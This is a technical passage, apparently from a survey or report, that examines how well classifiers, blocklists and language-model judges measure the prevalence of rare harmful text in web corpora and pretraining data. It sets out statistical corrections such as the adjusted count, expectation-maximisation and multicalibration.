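The detectors in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 540,000 labelled tweets from the same day and included GPT-5.1, a much more capable language model from OpenAI, among the detectors it tested. Prompted without labelled examples, GPT-5.1 had high sensitivity but very low precision.

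In the new study, an average of 0.29% of tweets in each language were hateful, and low precision is hard to avoid when hate is this rare. GPT-5.1 also gave each tweet a label but no score, so the researchers could not raise a threshold to increase precision. The older classifiers did give scores, and about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of tweets by score.

The prevalence of 0.29% is less than half of HateDay's 0.7%, although the tweets come from the same day. Much of the difference is probably due to how the studies defined hate. HateDay counted attacks on political groups, while the new study followed Twitter's policy, which covered characteristics such as race, religion and gender. The 0.29% figure gives each language equal weight. Weighting languages by their number of tweets lowers it to 0.23%, because English has many tweets and relatively little hate.

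### A classifier that won the test and lost in use

Anthropic had no labelled documents to test its weapons-related text filters on, so Chen and colleagues generated some. They produced the harmless documents by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A "helpful-only" version of the same model wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge from which O'Brien and colleagues also took their examples.

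Anthropic tested six kinds of classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. The small model that Anthropic later used on the whole corpus was trained on labelled examples instead and scored 0.94.

The ranking reversed when the researchers filtered a corpus and trained models on the result. Models trained on text filtered in two steps, with both the small classifier and the prompted one, scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than those trained on text filtered with the small classifier alone, although the aim was to lower that score. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may not convey a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do.

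The first explanation is plausible. The synthetic harmful documents answered questions from the same test that the researchers later gave the trained models, so their subject matter probably matched well, but their form didn't, because a chatbot's answer to an exam question looks little like a paper or a forum thread. The evaluation also favoured the prompted classifier, since the same model wrote and classified the documents.

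The two-step design might also explain the result. If the prompted classifier reviewed only the documents that the small one had flagged, it could clear some of them but could not flag any others. At a given threshold, the combined filter could not have higher sensitivity than the small classifier alone, however accurate the second step was.

A difference of 0.02 in F1 on this test is little evidence of how two classifiers would compare on a web corpus. F1 depends partly on precision, which changes with prevalence. A classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 3% has an F1 of 0.96 on a set that is half harmful and 0.06 on a corpus that is 0.1% harmful. On such a corpus, how two classifiers rank by F1 depends mostly on their false positive rates, but the amount of harmful text they leave behind depends on their sensitivities.

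### What a sensitivity of 98% was measured on

O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist of technical terms as the first stage of their filter. They report that, in a test set of 30,330 documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those with the kind of biological knowledge they wanted to remove. These target documents made up about 36% of the set.

| Source of test documents | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|
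| Originals, mostly scientific papers | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewritten versions | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web documents labelled by a language model | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

The researchers' labelled examples were nearly all papers, so they diversified them in three ways. They had a language model rewrite each target paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and kept all versions of a paper in the same set so that no test document was a rewritten training paper. They added harmless examples from other fields, including cybersecurity, physics and law. Finally, they had a larger language model label about 75,000 documents from their web corpus, and divided these between the training and test sets.

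The web documents cannot be used to estimate what the blocklist misses on the web, because the researchers took them all from documents that the blocklist had already flagged. Its sensitivity on them is therefore 100%, and would be even if it missed half of all the target documents on the web. The published results are consistent with this. Without the web documents, the blocklist caught 9,588 of 9,782 target documents (98.02%). Adding 1,027 automatic hits gives 10,615 of 10,809 (98.21%), which is the figure that O'Brien and colleagues report for the full set.

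The 98% shows that the blocklist covers the vocabulary of this scientific literature well. A language model extracted the terms from the 15,231 target papers in the training set, and they also appeared in nearly all of the target papers not used for extraction. The terms also remained after rewriting, at least when the model doing the rewriting was given the paper and could copy its wording.

A forum post that explains a laboratory technique in plain words might contain only one of the terms, or none. The second-stage classifier cannot catch such a post, because it receives only the documents that the blocklist passes on. The Nigerian study found a large gap between a set collected by keyword and a random sample. The gap is probably smaller here, since it's harder to explain how to modify a virus without technical terms than to insult someone without a known slur. The filtered models' much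 lower scores on hazardous knowledge also suggest that the filter caught much of the material. But neither point is a measurement of the blocklist's sensitivity on web text.

The blocklist's false positive rate on the test set does not apply to the web. The published precision implies that the blocklist flagged about 53% of the harmless test documents, even with the web documents excluded, but it flagged only 8.4% of the main corpus.

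### An audit of web corpora and its margin of error

Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt on real web pages. It flagged 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl, 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb. The gap between these shares and the true prevalence depends on the prompt's false positive and false negative rates, and the false positive rate is harder to determine.

The 491 expert-labelled pages have 167 toxic labels. A page can have more than one, but if each label belongs to a different page, the prompt's sensitivity of 79% means it found about 132 of the 167 toxic pages. Its precision of 87% means it flagged about 152 pages in total, so about 20 of the 324 non-toxic pages were false positives, a rate of 6%. The rate would be lower if some pages had several toxic labels.

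The prompt can't have a false positive rate of 6% on the web corpora, because it would then have flagged about 6% of the pages even if none were toxic, and it flagged at most 4.1%. The test pages were harder than random ones because the researchers drew most of them from pages that a first prompt had marked as possibly harmful. The published figures imply that the same prompt has a false positive rate of 16% on the OpenAI moderation set, which consists of short texts, while the rate on C4 can't be much above 2%.

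The actual false-positive rate on random pages could be anywhere from zero to about 2%, and the estimated prevalence changes greatly within that range. The table keeps sensitivity (r) at 79% and solves q = rp + f(1 − p) for the prevalence p, where q is the flagged share and f is the false-positive rate.

| Assumed false positives | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
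| 1% of non-toxic pages | 4.0% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 2% of non-toxic pages | 2.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 9.3% of topical pages, no others | 4.8% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

Using the measured precision instead, and assuming that 87% of flagged pages are toxic in every corpus, gives 4.5%, 2.3% and 4.3%, close to the flagged shares themselves. But about a third of the test pages were toxic, and precision falls as toxic pages become rarer unless the false positive rate falls too. For precision to stay at 87%, the false positive rate would have to be between 0.3% and 0.6%, at most a tenth of the 6% estimated on the test set. The rate may be that low, since most web pages are nothing like the difficult ones in the test set, but nobody has measured it.

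The last row of the table assumes that every false positive is a topical page, one that discusses a harm without promoting it. This is more realistic than spreading the errors evenly, because the prompt was known to be weak on pages that report on hate or violence. If all 20 or so false positives in the test set were topical, the prompt wrongly flagged about 9.3% of the topical pages there. The prompt labels about three times as many pages topical in FineWeb as in Common Crawl, so FineWeb would also have about three times as many false positives. Under this assumption, the gap between the two corpora widens from 0.2 percentage points to about 1.1.

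Sensitivity may also differ between the corpora. On the test set, it was 87% for sexual content but only 57% for ideological harm, such as health misinformation. More than half of the toxic pages the prompt flagged in Common Crawl were sexual, compared with about a quarter in C4. The prompt therefore probably misses a larger share of the toxic pages in C4, and assuming a sensitivity of 79% for every corpus would make C4 look cleaner than it is.

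Sensitivity also depends on which model is given the prompt. Mendu and colleagues tuned their prompt for GPT-4 Omni. When they gave it to other models, sensitivity on the same test pages was 55% with Gemini 2 Flash, 23% with Gemma 2 27B and 3% with a version of DeepSeek's R1. An audit that used one of these models and reported only the flagged share could have found a much smaller amount of toxic text in the same corpora.

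## Correcting a classifier's count for its error rates

The adjusted figures for Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb came from solving q = rp + f(1 − p) for the prevalence p. Tasche writes in *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) that researchers have known since at least the 1960s that they must track changes in prevalence between datasets. Epidemiologists call the usual correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. George Forman developed the idea for machine learning in papers of 2005 and 2008. The 2008 paper gave the field its usual definition of quantification, the task of estimating how many items of each class a collection contains when the labelled examples are not a random sample of it.

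If the error rates are right, the correction recovers the true prevalence. But when harmful text is rare, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate can double the estimate or make it negative.

### How far off the raw count is

Classify and count takes the flagged share q as the estimate of p. Dividing the equation for q by p and subtracting 1 gives the relative error of this estimate:

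(q − p)/p = f(1 − p)/p − (1 − r)

The first term is the number of false positives per harmful document, and the second is the share of harmful documents that the classifier misses. The second term never exceeds 1, because the classifier can at worst miss every harmful document, but the first has no upper limit, because p is in its denominator.

In the running example, prevalence is 0.1%, sensitivity is 95% and the false positive rate is 1%. The false positive term is then 9.99 and the miss term is 0.05, so the flagged share is about 11 times the true prevalence. A classifier that caught every harmful document at the same false positive rate would give a slightly worse count, because it would have no misses to offset some of the false positives.

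| True prevalence | Flagged share (r = 95%, f = 1%) | Flagged share ÷ true prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 1.04 |
| 1% | 1.94% | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 1.094% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 1.009% | 101 |

The raw count is nearly right on a benchmark where half or a tenth of the documents are harmful, so testing there doesn't reveal the error at low prevalence. At the bottom of the table, where prevalence is lowest, a tenfold drop in prevalence lowers the flagged share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

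Misses and false positives cancel when p = f/(f + 1 − r), which is 16.7% for this classifier. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold for language models that grade other models' answers. The raw score is too high below this threshold and too low above it.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the correction by training classifiers to produce equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Tasche finds that this can work only if the prevalence is nearly the same in the training and target collections. For example, a classifier that misclassifies 5% of each class gives the correct count on a set that is half harmful. On a corpus that is 0.1% harmful, it flags 5.1% of the documents, about 51 times the true share.

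### The adjusted count

Solving the equation for p gives the adjusted count:

p = (q − f)/(r − f)

To use it, a developer measures r on labelled harmful documents and f on labelled harmless ones, then runs the classifier over the target corpus to get q. Subtracting f from q removes the share that the classifier would flag if the corpus contained nothing harmful. The divisor, r − f, which statisticians call Youden's J, is how much the flagged share would rise if every document changed from harmless to harmful. In the running example, the estimated prevalence is (1.094% − 1%)/(95% − 1%), or 0.1%.

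The formula assumes that r and f are the same in the target corpus as on the labelled documents. Pure prevalence shift guarantees this. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, show that a weaker condition is enough. The texts within each class may change, as long as the distribution of the classifier's outputs within each class stays the same.

The result is sensitive to small errors because the numerator is the difference between two similar numbers. Suppose the true false positive rate is 1%, and the developer has the right values of q and r but a slightly wrong value of f.

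| Assumed false positive rate | Adjusted count (true prevalence 0.1%) |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.31% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 0.95% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 0.10% |
| 1.05% | 0.05% |
| 1.1% | −0.006% |

An estimate of 0.9% would normally count as a good measurement of a rate of 1%, yet it doubles the estimated prevalence.

Mistakes in sensitivity matter much less here. If a developer uses error rates r′ and f′ while the true rates in the corpus are r and f, the adjusted count is wrong by

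[p(r − r′) + (1 − p)(f − f′)]/(r′ − f′)

An error in the sensitivity has a weight of p, or 0.1%, and an error in the false positive rate has a weight of 1 − p, or 99.9%. If the true sensitivity is 95%, assuming 90% raises the estimate only from 0.100% to 0.106%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for language-model judges. When most of the graded answers are correct, the judge's sensitivity has the larger weight, so that field's advice about which error rate to measure more carefully may not suit a web corpus.

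### How many labels the correction needs

Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the adjusted count. For a corpus of n documents, with m₀ labelled harmless documents and m₁ labelled harmful ones, it is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

The three terms in the numerator come from the random errors in q, f and r. With 400 million documents, the first is negligible. The third is also tiny because it contains p², which is one in a million here. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the second term, the error in f, which depends on the number of labelled harmless documents.

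| Labelled harmless documents | Standard error of f (percentage points) | 95% interval for a prevalence of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.31% |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.20% |
| 400,000 | 0.016 | 0.07% to 0.13% |
| 4,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.09% to 0.11% |

Reaching a standard error of 0.005 percentage points thus takes about four million labelled harmless documents. Vaz and colleagues prove that, under prevalence shift, the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled sets each limit how fast any estimator can converge, so even hundreds of millions of unlabelled documents do not make up for a small labelled set.

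Lee and colleagues' full interval formula also adds one imaginary success and one failure to the counts used to estimate r and f. This helps when a strict classifier flags none of the labelled harmless documents, because the plain formula would then treat the false positive rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

They also suggest how to divide a labelling budget between the two classes. In the running example, their rule gives about 40 harmless documents for each harmful one, whereas minimising the variance formula directly gives about 460. The rule uses the flagged share in place of the prevalence, and here the flagged share is 11 times too high. Either division would leave few harmful documents for measuring r. The value of r barely affects the estimate of p, but it largely determines how much harmful content the filter leaves behind.

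Because the variance has J² in its divisor, halving J doubles the width of the interval if the measurement errors stay the same. At J = 0, the classifier flags both classes equally often, and its count contains no information about prevalence. For rare content, a lower false positive rate can matter more than a higher J, so choosing the threshold with the highest J, a rule Forman considered, does not always give the best count. A threshold with a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.01% has a J of only 0.5, compared with 0.94 in the running example. It would make a poor filter, but with 40,000 labelled harmless documents, the estimate's standard error is 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.05. However, the estimate becomes nearly proportional to 1/r, so if the sensitivity on the web were 25% instead of 50%, the estimate would be half the true prevalence.

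A developer could also spend the labels on a random sample of the corpus and count the harmful documents directly. Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's count beats this, for the same number of labels. For large samples, their condition is

p(1 − p)J² ≥ (1 − p)f(1 − f) + p r(1 − r)

In the running example, the left side is 0.0009 and the right side is 0.0099, so the adjusted count has about 11 times the variance of direct labelling. For the adjusted count to have the lower variance, the false positive rate would have to fall below about 0.085%, which is less than the prevalence itself. The condition is hard to meet even when the class is more common. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and none met it. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

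The main advantage of the adjusted count is that a developer can reuse existing labels. But those labels usually come from a benchmark set, where the classifier's error rates are least likely to match those in the corpus.

### Methods that use the scores

A threshold discards information, since it treats a document scored 0.51 and one scored 0.99 alike. Several methods use the scores themselves.

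The simplest of these, probabilistic classify and count, averages the scores over the corpus. As the two-score classifier showed earlier, this fails if the scores are calibrated only on the benchmark set. Bella and colleagues proposed a corrected version in 2010, and Vaz and colleagues place it in a larger family that they call ratio estimators:

p = (average in the corpus − average for harmless) / (average for harmful − average for harmless)

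The formula gives the adjusted count when the averaged quantity is 1 for flagged documents and 0 for the rest, and Bella and colleagues' method when it is the score. The two-score classifier averages 0.82 on harmful documents and 0.18 on harmless ones. In the corpus, 0.1% of the documents are harmful, so its average there is 0.18064. The estimate is therefore (0.18064 − 0.18)/(0.82 − 0.18), or 0.1%. The scores need not be calibrated, but their averages must differ between the classes, and their distribution within each class must be the same on the benchmark and in the corpus.

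**Expectation-maximisation.** Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed another approach in 2002. It uses the prior-odds correction, which turns benchmark scores into probabilities for a corpus of known prevalence, and finds the unknown prevalence by repetition:

1. Start with a guess for p, usually the benchmark prevalence b.
2. Correct each score s for that guess: s′ = s(p/b) / [s(p/b) + (1 − s)(1 − p)/(1 − b)].
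3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until p stops changing.

The procedure searches for the prevalence that makes the observed scores most likely, so it is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. It assumes prevalence shift and needs scores calibrated on the benchmark set, because step 2 treats them as probabilities.

When the harmful content is rare, a developer can also stop iterating too early. With the two-score classifier and a starting guess of 50%, the first four rounds give estimates of 18%, 8.9%, 5.7% and 4.1%. The estimate is still about 0.2% after 100 rounds and takes several hundred to settle near the true 0.1%. A developer who stopped when a round changed the estimate by less than 0.01 percentage points would report about 0.4%, four times the true value.

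**Matching score distributions.** A third approach sorts the scores into bins. Let u_k be the share of harmful benchmark documents that fall in bin k, v_k the share of harmless ones, and t_k the share of corpus documents. Under prevalence shift the corpus is a mixture of the two classes, so t_k should equal p·u_k + (1 − p)·v_k in every bin. The developer chooses the p that brings the mixture closest to the corpus. González-Castro and colleagues, in 2013, measured closeness by the Hellinger distance, which depends on the sum over bins of

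(√t_k − √(p·u_k + (1 − p)·v_k))²

With two bins, the mixture can usually match the corpus exactly, and the answer is the adjusted count. With more bins, the fit also tests the assumption. Suppose 80% of harmful benchmark documents score high and 15% score in the middle, compared with 0.5% and 4.5% of harmless ones. If 0.58% of a corpus scores high and 8% scores in the middle, the high bin implies a prevalence of 0.1% and the middle bin implies 33%. No single prevalence fits both bins, so something besides prevalence has changed.

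Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, use the same mixture in a Bayesian method that estimates the shares u_k and v_k together with p, so the final interval includes uncertainty about the error rates. They found that its advantage in precision over other methods grew as the classifier improved and as the labelled set became larger relative to the unlabelled one. Their unlabelled samples typically had 250 or 1,000 items, whereas a web corpus is so large that the labelled set is tiny by comparison, which makes it a less favourable case for the method. The method cannot return a negative prevalence, which could otherwise warn a developer that the error rates are wrong, so the developer has to inspect the fit instead.

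*Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2019) compared these methods in simulations where the prevalence-shift assumption held exactly. Scores in each class followed a normal distribution, and each setting had 100 simulated datasets. The plain adjusted count produced the longest confidence intervals. Maximum likelihood and the corrected score average produced the shortest most consistently. Matching by Hellinger distance sometimes produced intervals that missed the true value too often.

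Forman argued that good quantification methods make it possible to use a much less accurate classifier. The simulations suggest that the classifier's accuracy still considerably affects how precise the estimate is. With 500 unlabelled items, a true prevalence of 20% and known error rates, the adjusted count's 90% interval was 8.5 percentage points wide for a strong classifier and 19 for a weak one.

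Tasche also tested intervals that ignored the uncertainty in the error rates. When the error rates were estimated from only 100 labelled items, intervals meant to contain the true prevalence 90% of the time did so 64–75% of the time. Bootstrapping, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of both the labelled and unlabelled data, raised this to 91–95%. It also nearly doubled the width of the adjusted count's interval, from about 8 to 15 percentage points.

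Replacing negative estimates with zero caused a separate problem, because no negative values were left to balance the estimates that were too high. In a difficult setting, with a weak classifier, 50 unlabelled items and a true prevalence of 5%, the adjusted counts averaged 13.4%, and 52% of them were exactly 0 or 1. Vaz and colleagues show that such trimming is needed to control the estimate's squared error, but a developer who averages estimates over many parts of a corpus should average first and trim afterwards. The untrimmed value is also worth reporting, because a clearly negative one shows that the error rates are wrong.

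All of these simulations used prevalences of 5% or 20%, so they are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how well any of them would estimate a prevalence of 0.1%.

### A blocklist with a negative prevalence

Error rates measured on one set of documents may not hold on another, as with O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist of biological terms. Its published precision implies a false positive rate of about 53% on the test set without the web documents, but the rate is 69% when they are included.

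| | Without web documents | With web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.02% | 98.21% |
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |
| Implied false positive rate | 53.3% | 69.2% |
| Youden's J | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Adjusted count for the main corpus, 8.42% flagged | −100% | −209% |

Both adjusted counts are negative because the blocklist flagged a much smaller share of the main corpus than of the harmless test documents. A count cannot be negative, so at least one of the rates must be wrong for the corpus. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since the standard error of the 53% is less than half a percentage point.

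The false positive rate is almost certainly the main problem. As long as the blocklist flags target documents at least as often as others, its false positive rate on the corpus can't exceed 8.42%. The rate is higher on the test set because the harmless documents there were largely biology papers and rewritten versions of them, which share much of their vocabulary with the target papers, whereas most web pages contain few technical terms. The test set's web documents raise the rate further because the blocklist had already flagged all of them.

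Without the test set's false positive rate, we can say little about the prevalence. If the sensitivity of 98% held on the web, the prevalence could be anywhere from zero, if every flag were a false positive, to 8.6%, if none were.

Labels from the corpus itself narrow this range considerably. O'Brien and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to label 74,865 of the web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it classified 8,538 of them (11.4%) as target documents. If those documents were a random sample of the flagged ones and the model labelled them correctly, the target text that the blocklist caught made up 8.42% × 11.4%, or 0.96%, of the corpus. The blocklist's false positive rate on the web would then be about 7.5%, a seventh of its rate on the test set. The prevalence would be about 1% if the sensitivity was 98%, and 1.9% if it was 50%.

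The researchers' two-stage filter, with a classifier threshold of 0.5, removed a similar 0.94% of the corpus. They trained the classifier partly on the same model's labels, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

### Correcting language-model judges

Researchers who use a language model as a judge of other models' answers face the same problem. The judge makes mistakes, so the share of answers it marks correct is a biased estimate of the true share. Lee and colleagues apply the adjusted count to these scores. In their simulations, the judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 answers to grade and 200 human labels for measuring its error rates. The corrected 95% intervals contained the graded model's true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

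They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and treated the human votes as the truth. For all six models tested, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rate (the share of comparisons that a model wins). The intervals covered the true win rate in 95–99% of random splits of the data, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. An interval that wide can still be informative about a win rate, but it would be almost useless for estimating a prevalence of 0.1%.

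Lee and colleagues also compared the adjusted count with other estimators when the labelled set had a different share of correct answers from the test set. One estimator applied the labelled set's precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive, to the test set. It was biased because precision changes with prevalence. Prediction-powered inference, which adds the judge's average error on the labelled set to its score on the test set, was also biased. Only the adjusted count stayed unbiased, but the simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate fixed, as the adjusted count requires.

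They justify that condition by noting that researchers use the same judge and prompt on both sets. This keeps the classifier fixed, but its error rates also depend on the texts. In Mendu and colleagues' audit, the same GPT-4 Omni prompt had an implied false positive rate of 16% on one test set and at most about 2% on C4.

Fiedler studied what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct its scores for another model. Such borrowing looks especially useful for comparisons. If two collections A and B share the same error rates, the false positive rate cancels from the numerator of the difference:

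p_B − p_A = (q_B − q_A)/J

The estimated gap between Common Crawl and C4 shows this cancellation. It stayed between 2.5 and 2.6 percentage points whether the assumed false positive rate was zero, 1% or 2%, even though the two estimated prevalences changed greatly. But if the error rates differ between the collections, the correction magnifies the resulting bias by dividing it by J.

In one set of Fiedler's simulations, the true difference in accuracy between the models was 5 percentage points, and the judge had a J of 0.3 on the first model's answers. The bias from sharing error rates grew as the judge's J on the second model's answers rose. When that J reached 0.6, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

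Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Because the questions have known answers, Fiedler could check every estimate. The table gives the difference in accuracy, Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, in percentage points. "Borrowed" means the correction applied error rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models.

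| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw | Corrected, borrowed rates | Corrected, each model's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, the raw scores already favoured the wrong model, and correcting them with borrowed error rates roughly doubled or nearly tripled the false gap. The 95% intervals for the corrected gaps excluded zero, so a researcher would have confidently reported the wrong model as better. Mistral Large marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Applying Qwen's rates to Gemma 3 therefore lowered Gemma 3's estimated accuracy from 70% to 24%, when its true accuracy was 77%.

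Using each model's own error rates removed the confident mistake, but the resulting estimates were almost uninformative. For biology with Mistral Large, the interval was −64 to +53 percentage points, because the judge's J on Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09. Prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model's own answers, identified the right winner in biology, although it put the lead at about 14 points.

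Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. The biology comparisons clearly failed this check. The mathematics comparisons passed, but correcting with borrowed error rates still gave Qwen a confident lead when the two models were practically tied. Passing the check is therefore not enough to justify borrowing error rates.

A developer who applies benchmark error rates to a web corpus is also using rates measured on different texts, and those texts usually differ from the corpus much more than two models' answers to the same questions differ from each other. Checking J on the corpus would require labelled harmful and harmless documents from it, which the developer hoped to do without.

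## Estimating prevalence when the kind of text also changes

The adjusted count works only if the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in the corpus as on the labelled documents. But each rate is an average over many kinds of text, so both rates change when the mix changes, even if the classifier performs the same on each kind.

### One classifier, two mixes

Suppose a classifier looks for dangerous biology in scientific papers and forum posts, with these invented rates:

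| | Harmful share | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| Forum posts | 0.2% | 50% | 1% |

The developer labels a set that is half papers and half forum posts, then wants to know the prevalence in a corpus that is 10% papers and 90% forum posts. All the figures above are the same in the labeled set and the corpus, but the overall rates differ.

| | Labelled set | Corpus |
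|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 2.6% | 0.68% |
| Sensitivity | 88.5% | 79.4% |
| False positive rate | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Flagged share | 7.5% | 2.4% |

Overall sensitivity is the average of the sources' sensitivities, weighted by each source's share of the harmful documents. Papers supply 96% of the harmful documents in the labelled set but 74% in the corpus, so overall sensitivity moves towards the forum posts' 50%. The overall false positive rate is weighted by each source's share of the harmless documents, and the papers' share of those falls from 49% in the labelled set to 10% in the corpus.

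The adjusted count for the corpus is −3.6% when calculated with the labelled set's rates. If the developer had instead labelled the collection with few papers and estimated prevalence in the other one, the result would have been 7.3%, nearly three times the true 2.6%.

A developer who knows where each document came from can correct each source separately. The classifier flags 14% of the papers and 1.098% of the forum posts, which gives adjusted counts of 5% and 0.2%. Weighting these by 10% and 90% gives the correct 0.68%. This requires labelled examples from every source, and it fails if the texts within a source also differ in some unrecorded way.

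Researchers still often apply one pair of error rates to all their data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviews were similar. The researchers measured the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and used them to correct its count of similar pairs among 65,704. Their confidence intervals account for the small size of the labelled set, but not for the possibility that it contains a different mix of pairs from the larger set. The researchers acknowledge that the correction assumes constant error rates.

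### Six methods on shifted product reviews

González and colleagues tested the main estimation methods on Amazon reviews of books and electronics, using the star ratings as true labels. They trained a simple classifier on 5,000 reviews, then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. They changed only the prevalence by randomly drawing more or fewer positive reviews, and changed the mix of text by altering the ratio of book reviews to electronics reviews.

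The table gives the average error in percentage points when half of the training reviews were positive. In the second and fourth columns of figures, the classifier trained only on electronics reviews and the test samples contained only book reviews. In the third, the share of book reviews rose by 50 percentage points.

| Method | Prevalence rises to 75%, same mix | Full change of mix, same prevalence | Prevalence rises to 75%, half the change of mix | Prevalence rises to 75%, full change of mix |
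|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 6.8 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 23.1 |
| Adjusted count | 1.9 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| Score average | 9.8 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| Corrected score average | 1.8 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Matching score distributions | 1.7 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 1.5 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 23.6 |

Expectation-maximisation was the best method when only the prevalence changed and the worst when only the mix of text changed. It treats any change in the scores as a change in prevalence, so if book reviews get different scores from electronics reviews, a change in the mix makes it estimate a change in prevalence that never happened. The plain score average showed the opposite pattern. Most earlier studies tested methods only under prevalence shift, so a developer who relied on them would probably choose expectation-maximisation.

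With both changes at full strength, every method was off by at least about 19 points. When prevalence fell to 25% instead, classify and count was off by only 2.9 points, presumably because two biases cancelled each other out.

González and colleagues also found that errors partly cancelled by chance when they changed only the number of positive book reviews. The corrected methods became less accurate, as expected, but classify-and-count and the score average improved. Both overestimate when prevalence falls, but here most of the remaining positive reviews were about electronics. The classifier missed more of those because two thirds of its positive training examples were about books, and the extra misses offset part of the overestimate.

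Finally, they changed the number of stars that counted as positive, which is concept shift. Every method got worse as the two definitions of positive became more different. They conclude that no existing method withstands all the shifts they simulated.

The reversal in the ranking probably carries over to harmful text on the web, but the sizes of the errors don't, because most of these tests used far higher prevalences. The adjusted count's worst errors are directly relevant to rare content, since they came when only 2% of the training reviews belonged to one of the classes. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the adjusted count's divisor, Youden's J, was below 0.05.

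### When averaging probabilities works

If a classifier's score equals each text's chance of being harmful, the score stays correct under covariate shift, and the prevalence in any collection is the average score. The developer can observe which texts the corpus contains, so they don't need to correct the average or guess p beforehand. This is why averaging the scores did best when only the ratio of books to electronics changed.

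The score average did badly in the first column because González and colleagues raised the share of positive reviews within each product category. A review with ambiguous wording was then more likely to be positive than before, but its score stayed the same. The average score therefore moves by only a fraction of the true change in prevalence, and that fraction equals the gap between the two classes' average scores. For the two-score classifier described earlier, the gap is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, so a 25-point rise in prevalence would raise the average score by 16 points and leave an error of 9. The score average's error in the experiment was 9.8.

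A change in prevalence need not bias the estimate if a change in the mix of texts explains it. In the example of papers and forum posts, prevalence falls from 2.6% to 0.68% only because there are fewer papers, so a score calibrated within each source would still give the correct prevalence. A score calibrated only overall would give the wrong one. In the labelled set, 30.5% of flagged documents and 0.32% of unflagged ones are harmful, and applying these shares to the corpus gives a prevalence of 1.04%, which is about 50% too high. This method underestimates the harmful share of papers by 0.46 percentage points and overestimates that of forum posts by the same amount. The errors cancel in the labelled set, where the two sources are equally common, but nine in ten documents in the corpus are forum posts, so the overestimate dominates.

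### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration removes such errors by requiring the scores to be calibrated within many groups of texts. The groups can overlap, so one document might count as a paper, a long text and a text about viruses. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018). It began as a fairness criterion, meant to stop a model from being right on average but wrong about particular groups of people.

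Write h(X) = 1 if a text belongs to a group and 0 if it doesn't. The scores s(X) are multicalibrated if, for every group on a chosen list,

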